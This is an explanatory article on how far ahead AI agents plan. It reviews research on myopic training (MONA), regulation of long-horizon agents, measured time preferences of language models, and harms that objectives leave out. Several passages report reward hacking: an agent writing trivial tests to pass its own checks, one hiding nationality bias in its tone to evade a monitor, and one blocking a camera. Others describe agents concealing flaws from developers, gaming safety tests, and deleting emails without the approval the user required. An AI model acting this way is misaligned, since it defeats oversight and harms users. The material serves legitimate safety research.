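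Developers may also use short episodes to create long-term goals on purpose. They could reward an agent today for decisions expected to raise profits over three years. The agent might learn to pursue those profits, or it might learn to impress its assessors. Carlsmith notes that even good assessors may be able to tell that the company will likely succeed, but not whether the agent's plan will seriously harm outsiders. A reward given after three years could reflect that harm, if someone measured it. Training on forecasts can therefore produce an agent that pursues long-term profit and gives no weight to the outsiders it affects.

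A system might also pursue reward as a final goal, and its horizon would then depend on whose reward it counts. If it counts only its own reward in the current episode, the prospect of continued use gives it no reason to behave well. But if it counts the reward of every copy of the model, including future ones, it has a reason to hide any behaviour that developers would correct.

The text that language models learn from may encourage the broader view, because people usually refer to an AI model by one name, as if all its copies were one individual. Training a model to have a consistent character could strengthen this. Training works against the broader view only when that view reduces the model's reward in the current episode. Suppose a model cheats on a task and then, in a separate episode, can earn reward for honestly reporting what it did. A model that counts only the current episode's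 reward confesses. A model that counts every copy's reward may give up the reward for honesty by keeping quiet, so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited. Training would then either push it towards pursuing only the current episode's reward or teach it to confess now to protect its longer-term aim. The second outcome requires more planning, and models built in the near future may not manage it. If episodes never affect one another, both kinds of model can earn the same reward, so training does little to favour either.

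### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the method in the DeepMind study, is meant to train agents to carry out long tasks without learning long-term strategies that people can't understand. It targets reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two actions that would not earn the reward separately, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have caught.

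Under MONA, training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or another AI system, estimates how much that action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer does not use the action's actual outcome.
3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and credits the action with the total.
4. The agent takes its next action. Whatever it earns later does not change the credit for the first one.

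For the agent, this is the same as setting γ to 0 and adding the overseer's approval to the reward. In the factory, dumping waste saves 1 immediately. An overseer who foresees the illness and discounts at γ = 0.99 per month would subtract 3.7, so the agent would learn not to dump. The overseer could also approve closing for twenty months to rebuild, although the agent earns nothing from sales in the meantime. But if the overseer doesn't know that people drink the water, the total reward for dumping is 1 and the agent learns to dump. MONA moves the long horizon from the agent to the overseer, so late harms count only as far as the overseer foresees and cares about them.

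Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

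Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The researchers told the agent to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and repeated each kind of training ten times.

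After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

The second setting involved made-up loan applications. The agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers set up the data so that the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so it could average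 at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality.

The agent with ordinary training scored above 0.4, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught it. The agent had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more negative tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. If so, an agent can learn to hide discriminatory reasoning even without a penalty for revealing it.

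The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a 4-by-4 grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. The researchers varied the number of steps over which they optimised the agent's behaviour. A one-step agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. In a real task, developers would not know how many steps the shortest hack required.

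MONA also depends on the overseer not using outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on decisions that a separate, unchanging model made from the agent's summaries. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of the summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. At the extreme, basing approval on the real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

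Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the effects of imperfect approval. The DeepMind team had calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, which a developer would not have for a new task. Heath instead used approval from two simple models that learned to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour or a hack.

| Training method in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
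|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that the DeepMind team released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it, as Heath points out, so the 0% in that row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

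Even with good approval, a MONA agent gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't see, including good ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could have learned it, because an overseer would probably not have approved it. They prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval is ideal, and does at least as well as a given expert if the approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do from each state. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

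MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that listed the expected answers instead of working them out. MONA also can't guarantee that a system will be short-sighted, because it changes only what training rewards. A model could already have a long-term goal, or learn to plan for itself while earning reward one step at a time. Richard Ngo raised a version of this objection to myopic training in 2020.

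### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

Designers can limit the horizon more directly if an agent plans by searching through possible futures. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, does this as a safety measure, using the moving window described earlier. His agent runs indefinitely and learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, but never plans more than N steps ahead.

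Holtman expects such an agent to be easier to supervise, because it will never work to gain new abilities that would help it only after more than N steps. Errors in how its reward function values the distant future will also have no immediate effect on its behaviour. If people had to fight it, they could exploit its short-sightedness, for example by making preparations that would not affect it until more than N steps later.

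The window needs to be short compared with the time a dangerous plan would take. A planning horizon of a day gives no protection against an agent that can copy itself to other computers within an hour. Step length matters for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers who use MONA to keep steps much smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage, and note that this could severely limit a system far more capable than people.

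Short horizons also make agents less useful. Suppose the factory agent plans over a moving window without discounting. Rebuilding takes 20 months and then triples sales, so the agent will rebuild only if its window is at least 31 months long. With a 24-month window, it sells 24 batches by carrying on and only 12 by rebuilding. An overseer's approval can make up for some of this loss, as in MONA, but only for investments whose value the overseer recognises. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a related result, explained in a later section, linking the patience that makes agents useful to their resistance to shutdown.

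A 24-month window also leaves out the illness that dumping causes after thirty months in the earlier example, even if the objective penalises that illness heavily. Because an agent with Holtman's design ignores effects beyond the window, its mistakes about the distant future do no harm, but it also can't act on correct concern about that future.

MONA has a related problem with slow harms that nobody foresees. Ordinary training can penalise dumping after residents fall ill, if the episode is long enough and the reward measures their health. Under MONA, the overseer cannot judge an action by its outcome, so someone has to recognise the danger in advance. Overseers could still learn about it from medical research or other factories.

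Developers cannot assume that a slightly longer horizon will make an agent more useful. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that plans two steps ahead loses 91, because the plan that seems best over two steps turns out badly at the third.

Another objection is that a short-sighted agent may build a far-sighted one. Suppose an agent's objective is to deliver the best possible scheduling program by Friday. The best program may plan years ahead. The agent has no goals for those years, but it has no reason to avoid building a system that does.

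The agent would build such a system because it was useful, even though its ideal successor, by its present preferences, would stop caring at the same date it does. Limiting the agent's own planning does not address this danger, so developers would also have to restrict the programs it can write and run, or have an overseer judge the long-term effects of whatever it builds.

### Proposals to regulate long-horizon agents

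Some researchers want the law to limit agents that plan far ahead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues focus on "long-term planning agents", especially those that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. They start with an agent that maximises its reward, which people may at some point withhold. A capable enough agent could secure more reward by removing people's control over it, and deceiving them may help it do so.

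Cohen and colleagues argue that ordinary safety testing may not reveal this. An agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, and giving it one would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. An abstract of the article also mentions mandatory reporting.

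The proposal depends on identifying which agents are capable enough to be dangerous. A task-length horizon of a week does not show that a system plans over long periods better than people do. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, notes that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training, and argues that this is no longer a good enough measure of an agent's abilities. Much of an agent's planning ability can come from computation it does while working. This computation is also hard to regulate, because several copies of an agent can search for a plan in parallel and an agent can store results for later use.

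Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once they had enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of the actions an agent can take, a proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending commands to other software, and leave out the agent's internal reasoning. When several agents worked together, the limit would apply to their combined actions. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

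Regulators could check such a limit more easily than an agent's goals, and it would give people regular chances to intervene. But a plan that becomes dangerous only at its thousandth action may look safe in every test that stops after 999 actions. The limit also doesn't restrict how far ahead an agent plans, since an agent could include the human check in its plan and try to pass it.

A limit on autonomous action also doesn't restrict how late the consequences arrive. Opening a valve takes one action, even if the waste makes people ill thirty months later. Osogami assumes that developers will exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, but to exclude this one they would have to know about the water supply. The limit therefore gives more protection against an agent that needs many steps to gain control than against one that can do slow damage with a single permitted action.

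Major rules on advanced AI have mostly used training computation as their measure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later repealed, did so. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which brings extra obligations for its provider, though the Act also allows for other criteria. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*).

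The Act's numerical threshold measures the computation used in training, not an agent's horizon. Osogami estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. That figure stays the same whether someone uses the model to answer one question or to run a factory unsupervised for a year.

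## Measured time preferences of language models

Researchers estimate how heavily a language model weighs the future by observing its choices in tests that psychologists and economists developed for people. They use this indirect method because training doesn't set a fixed value that outsiders could look up.

### Money now or more money later

The standard test offers a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. After many such questions, the researcher fits the answers to a hyperbolic formula:

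V = A/(1+kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is its value today. k measures impatience, as κ did in the earlier discussion of hyperbolic discounting. Someone who finds $31 today and $85 in a week equally attractive has a k of about 0.25. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a 27-question version of this test to four models and compared them with people from a 1999 study of heroin patients.

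| Who answered | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| A Gemini model | 0.0016 | 625 |
| A Claude model | 0.0016 | 625 |
| People without addiction | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

Every model had a discount rate k below 0.005, so a reward would take more than 200 days to lose half its value. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the models as discounting three to eight times less steeply than people. The threefold figure comes from Qwen3-4B prompted to answer as a heroin patient. With ordinary prompts, the models discounted five to eight times less steeply.

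This patience largely disappeared when they varied the amounts. For the two Qwen models, they adjusted the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, until they found the amount at which the model's answer changed. They tested the models both answering directly and reasoning step by step first.

| Model and method | Questions with a flip point, out of 27 | Median k |
|---|---|---|
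| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 26 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 10 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 8 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 12 | 0.046 |

By this measure, both models are less patient than people. At its questionnaire value of k, Qwen3-4B should prefer anything above $31.54 in a week to $31 today. When it reasoned before answering, it chose the $31 even over $620. It had earlier rejected $85 partly because of "potential inflation", though inflation could hardly matter over seven days. The median leaves out questions like this one, where no amount changed the answer, so it understates how often the model chose immediate money.

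Reasoning had a different effect on Qwen3-8B. When it reasoned as a heroin patient, it chose the later sum in 22 of the 27 original questions, often citing recovery and self-control. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had the same $54 at once. The written reasoning also did not reliably predict the choice. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 over $924 and the $925 over $47.

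### Whether the answers form a discount curve

Studies of other models differ on whether language models are more or less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated that a GPT model valued a dollar due in a year at 31 to 37 cents. The model was somewhat more patient in languages whose grammar marks the future less strictly. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo fitted the hyperbolic formula to choices with delays from one month to 50 years. Every model they tested discounted more steeply than people.

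*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people from 53 countries and found the opposite, with the models clustered at the patient end. But four of the seven had a discount factor above 1, which means they valued money more the later it arrived. These studies asked different questions, so together they don't establish that newer models are more patient, though they may be.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size.

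They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. This doesn't follow from the hyperbolic shape of the curve, because a hyperbola can be steep or shallow. With a discount parameter k of 1 per month, a reward five years away keeps less than 2% of its value, while at k = 0.01 it keeps about 62%. They also excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the trend covers only models that answered more consistently.

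Language models often seem to choose inconsistently between sooner and later rewards. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a sum today or a larger sum later (about $25, $55 or $85). A model with an ordinary time preference should choose the later sum more often as the premium grows and the delay shrinks. Most models didn't follow this pattern, including several that reason before answering. Researchers can still fit a discount parameter k to such answers, but it wouldn't predict the model's next choice.

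### Choosing a payment that arrives in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models 960 questions each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. In questions with a deadline one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so it was the correct answer however patient the model was.

The study's main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the ten-year sum about half the time (47 to 53%) because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. Swapping the order reversed at least 94% of its answers. An older version of Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the late payment 92% of the time with a five-year deadline. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose coherently in 95 to 100% of cases.

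Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule of taking the early payment if the deadline is under ten years away. However, a model that reasoned correctly would give the same answers, because the larger sum arrives at exactly ten years. Moving that payment to year seven would help distinguish the two explanations.

A model can also handle deadlines correctly without having a stable time preference. When the question had no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum 94% of the time if it was listed second and 17% of the time if it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either order.

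### Patience in simulated tasks

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, infers language models' patience from how they respond to job offers. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one offer a day. Accepting an offer fixes the worker's wage for life. A patient worker holds out for a better offer, so the lowest wage the model accepts implies a discount factor.

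The open models tested had average discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8 per day. Even 0.8 gives an effective horizon of only five days. The estimates also depended on the story. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the version about a job raised the factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4.

A low discount factor here may reflect poor calculation, since a model could accept a bad offer because it misjudged the chance of a better one. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit they were already receiving, which no discount factor can explain. A higher stated daily chance of death should also make a worker less willing to wait for a better offer, but it had no clear effect on the lowest acceptable wage in seven of the eight models. In the eighth, OLMo 2, that wage tended to be higher when the chance of death was higher.

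*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. In each of about 20 simulated minutes, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose whether to eat for a reward of 1 or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. An agent that discounts exponentially should wait if its discount factor per minute is above roughly 0.965.

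In 19,200 runs, about 76% of the agents waited to the end, 12.5% ate at the first opportunity, and the remaining 12% or so waited for a while and then ate. Impatience alone can't explain this last group, because the larger reward gets closer every minute, so an agent that had reason to wait at the start had even more reason to wait later.

The prompts explain much of the variation. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for agents with a child's persona as for agents with an adult's. Requiring agents to question themselves before each choice raised the odds of eating by 42%, although the researchers had expected it to help agents wait. Agents that couldn't see what others were doing had 22% lower odds of eating than those that could. When the researchers removed the prompts about age and craving for sweets, nearly every agent waited.

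### Changing a model's time preference

A developer or user may be able to set a model's patience deliberately through prompts. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They measured the difference between the average discount factors under the two instructions. The factors could range only from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33.

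Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o discounted more, not less, when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. Telling a model that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe made no consistent difference.

This test can't distinguish moderate patience from extreme patience. The highest discount factor it could register, 0.95 per four weeks, still gives an outcome a year away only about half the weight of an immediate one. The test also measures how well a model follows an instruction about time, which may differ from how it chooses without one. Still, the effect of such instructions matters because companies deploy agents with instructions about their role.

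Researchers can also steer a model by changing its activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on short-term and long-term answers to the same questions, and found a pattern that distinguished the two. They then added this pattern to the activations while the model was running to push it toward one kind of answer, or subtracted it to push it toward the other.

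At the most effective setting tested, adding the pattern multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. It also changed the model's answers to open questions. When the question was what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge, adding the pattern produced an answer about resilience and shared vision, while subtracting it produced one that emphasised immediate communication and deadlines. Stronger steering made the output incoherent.

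The pattern was easiest to read in layer 26, where it identified the type of answer with 99.2% accuracy, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. The layer where a developer can best detect a model's time preference may therefore not be the best layer for changing it.

Another language model scored the open-ended answers, partly on whether they used words associated with the short or long term, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human judgments. Some of the change may therefore be in vocabulary. Stronger evidence would be a steered agent spending more effort on later results.

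Cook and colleagues could steer Phi 4's patience across a wide range in the job task, though never above a discount factor of about 0.85. Gemma 3 didn't respond to the steering. Steering for patience and steering for risk tolerance had similar effects, so it's hard to know which of the two they were changing.

Further training may be another way to set a model's time preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices followed those levels closely. They didn't test time preference.

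### From answers about money to conduct

When a language model chooses $85 in a week over $31 today, it receives neither sum, so its answer may reflect what people usually say, what an economics textbook recommends, or which option came first. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they choose. The paper does not measure time preference, but it cites research by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take.

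A comparable test of patience would let an agent spend the first hours of a long programming job on checks that save time only near the end. An agent trained on short episodes might skip these checks even if the same model always chose the larger, later payment in a questionnaire. Or it might do them because good programmers do, without giving much weight to later outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster found that the models they tested generally ranked investments consistently, but the strength of a preference changed when the options were reordered or a clearly worse one was added. These changes affected the choice only when a model was close to indifferent. Tests of time preference estimate k from those close choices, so the estimate may be unstable even when a model's easy choices are stable.

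Even a reliable estimate of k would not show which harms a system counts. In the earlier factory example, at k = 0.0016 per day, the loss of 5 after thirty months counts as about 2 today, so the agent would not pollute to save 1. At the human value of 0.013, the loss counts as about 0.4, and the agent would pollute. But the agent's objective sets the loss at 5, and questions about money don't measure that.

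Mazeika and colleagues had to ask GPT-4o separate questions to study how it weighs different people's welfare. They estimated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which nobody could have inferred from its choices between $1,000 now and more money later.

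## Harms the objective leaves out, and penalties meant to prevent them

An agent's objective determines how much weight a harm has before it is discounted for delay, so a harm the objective leaves out has no weight at any discount rate. Designers can't list every harm in advance, so some researchers have proposed penalizing an agent for any change it makes to the world.

### Why patience gives an omitted harm no weight

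Suppose plans A and B bring an agent the same reward at every step, but B also makes people ill. The difference in value between the plans is

V(A) − V(B) = Σ γᵗ(rₜᴬ − rₜᴮ) = Σ γᵗ × 0 = 0

This holds for every discount factor, which is why even a patient factory agent pollutes when the illness never affects its output.

Patience can still change how much harm an agent causes that its objective leaves out, because it affects which plan the agent picks. At γ = 0.99, the factory agent from earlier sections rebuilds and triples its output, while at γ = 0.9 it carries on as before. If waste is proportional to output, the patient agent releases three times as much waste each month after rebuilding as the impatient one does.

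Designers may omit a harm from an objective because they lack time, make a mistake or don't know which outcomes people would prefer, as Turner (2022) notes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Turner quotes Dario Amodei and colleagues, who warn that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may give no weight to the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

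Even an objective about the environment can leave out harm to people. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell imagines people asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine develops a catalyst that restores the water through a very fast reaction between the sea and the atmosphere, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate. If the objective counts only the acidity of the water, their deaths have no direct weight, no matter how long they take.

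### A small model of a partial objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an agent that keeps optimizing an incomplete measure of what people value. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the agent's objective leaves out at least one. Because resources are limited, the agent eventually reaches a point where it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

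For example, suppose an agent divides nine units of a resource among output, air and water. People's welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of any one adds less than the unit before. The agent starts with 1 unit in output and 4 each in air and water, and its objective counts only output.

| Output (the agent's score) | Air | Water | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
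| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

Welfare rises at first because output was scarce. It peaks when the shares are equal, then falls well below its starting level while the agent's score keeps rising. Anyone who checked only the early results would conclude that the agent was helping. Including more attributes in the objective reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the agent maximises the sum of the square roots of output and air but ignores water, it puts 4.5 units into each of the first two, and welfare is 4.24.

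Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any water were left, the agent could still trade some of it for output, so it would not have settled.

In the nine-unit case, the lowest level is zero, so welfare never drops below 3.00. But some things can get much worse than that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that welfare can fall below any given level if the lowest level of an omitted attribute is low enough. Their proof assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is roughly true when people gain less from each additional unit of an attribute.

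One example of the problem is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective covers only two of these, and total welfare eventually falls whichever two they choose.

These results don't depend on how the agent searches for improvements. They don't depend on a discount rate either, because time in the model only marks how far the optimisation has gone. A real agent that discounted steeply might stop sooner if taking more water reduced its output now and raised it only later. But it would stop because of the lost output, and its objective would still give no weight to the people who drink the water.

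In the model, requiring the agent to leave every attribute its objective omits unchanged would solve the problem. If the agent starts with 1 unit in output, 3 in air, 3 in water and 2 idle, it can raise output only by using the idle units, which brings welfare to 5.20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that outside the model it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

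People could instead revise the objective while the agent works. This guarantees nothing if the agent may be wasteful, because it could ruin the water for a tiny increase in output before anyone reacted. In that case, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, they can guarantee some improvement by having it pursue the attributes that matter most to them at that moment.

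Combining the two approaches works better. Starting from 1, 4 and 4, people could tell the agent to balance output and air while holding water fixed, which raises welfare from 5.00 to 5.16. Balancing output and water next raises it to 5.19, and further rounds bring it closer to 5.20. But people need to see what has changed before each revision. They see it at once in the model, but the factory's waste takes thirty months to make anyone ill.

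### Resources in places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test whether leaving people out of an agent's objective is harmless when its goals lie elsewhere. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent chooses an action in each region at every step. Some actions require resources, such as energy, materials or technology, and some produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

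Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region where people live, and can build solar panels there that produce more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the extra energy lets the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the people's region. If the energy is of no use elsewhere, some optimal plans still take it, because taking it leaves the agent no worse off.

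A little concern for the region may not be enough to change this. If the resources are worth 5 to the agent's goals elsewhere, and the agent scores the best state of the people's region only 3 higher than the worst, every optimal plan still involves taking resources from the region. The agent has a reason to leave the region alone only if doing so matters at least as much to it as the gain elsewhere.

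Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy universe made of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent's objective is to have as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. If 1s in one region don't count toward the objective and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If 1s there do count, it turns bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

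The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The agent finds the best possible plan and knows what every action will do.
- Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.
- Extra resources never get in the agent's way.
- The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing there can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule.
- Only the final state counts, so the agent does not discount.

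The last assumption removes a reason to leave a region alone. Suppose covering a meadow with solar panels reduces the factory agent's output by ten batches now and adds half a batch every month starting next month. The extra output is worth 4.5 batches now at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99, so only the agent with γ = 0.99 builds on the meadow. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent would build there however long the panels took to make up for the lost batches, provided they did so before the end.

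The theorems show only that the agent takes some action that yields resources in the people's region, which could be as mild as putting panels on an unused roof or buying electricity. The agent trades with people when trade is the best way to get what they have. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect it to stop trading if it becomes powerful enough to gain more by force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful machine would probably gain more from Earth's resources than it used up collecting them. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold around 100 million joules on average. Some writers have argued that such a machine would not bother with Earth because space holds so many resources, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent can take resources from both. Their argument is reasonable, but the theorems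 don't determine how much an agent would use up in collecting Earth's resources, especially if people resisted.

### Whether language models supply what the objective leaves out

In both models, the agent's goal is a fixed formula. Thorstad objects that we can't assume advanced systems will receive their goals this way. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly specified goals. His example is GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours to cure cancer. He adds that systems trained in a wider range of situations should misunderstand their goals less often, and that many known failures come from very simple agents.

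Turner answers this kind of argument by saying that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it. A plan's score depends on the objective, and knowing that people would disapprove doesn't lower the score. This is right for the agents in the two models but less decisive for language models, because the training that teaches them about human concerns may also lead them to act on those concerns. Researchers can test whether they do so reliably during long tasks.

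*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent does so. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume the task but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking.

Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios of this kind and ran each in four versions, five times per model. The versions differed in conversation length and in whether the latest request repeated the rule. Nobody in the scenarios tried to trick the agent. The table gives results for long conversations. Its last column counts cases where a model finished the task safely when the request repeated the rule but unsafely when it did not.

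| Model | Unsafe, rule repeated | Unsafe, rule not repeated | Safe only with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

In short conversations, GPT-5.5 broke the rule only 1% of the time even without a reminder, so the failure seems to come from the long gap between the rule and the action. Llama's 8.5% makes it look safer than it was, because it rarely finished a task safely even with the reminder.

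Small risks also add up over a long run. If the chance of breaking a rule is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance of breaking it at least once in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that lower bound is about 63% after 100 opportunities. An agent that works for months therefore has more chances to do damage, whatever its discount rate.

Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard that stores each rule, adds it to later requests where it applies, and checks the agent's actions before they take effect. GPT-5.5 had no such failures with this safeguard. The safeguard can only enforce rules that somebody has stated, so it would not protect the people downstream if nobody had mentioned the water.

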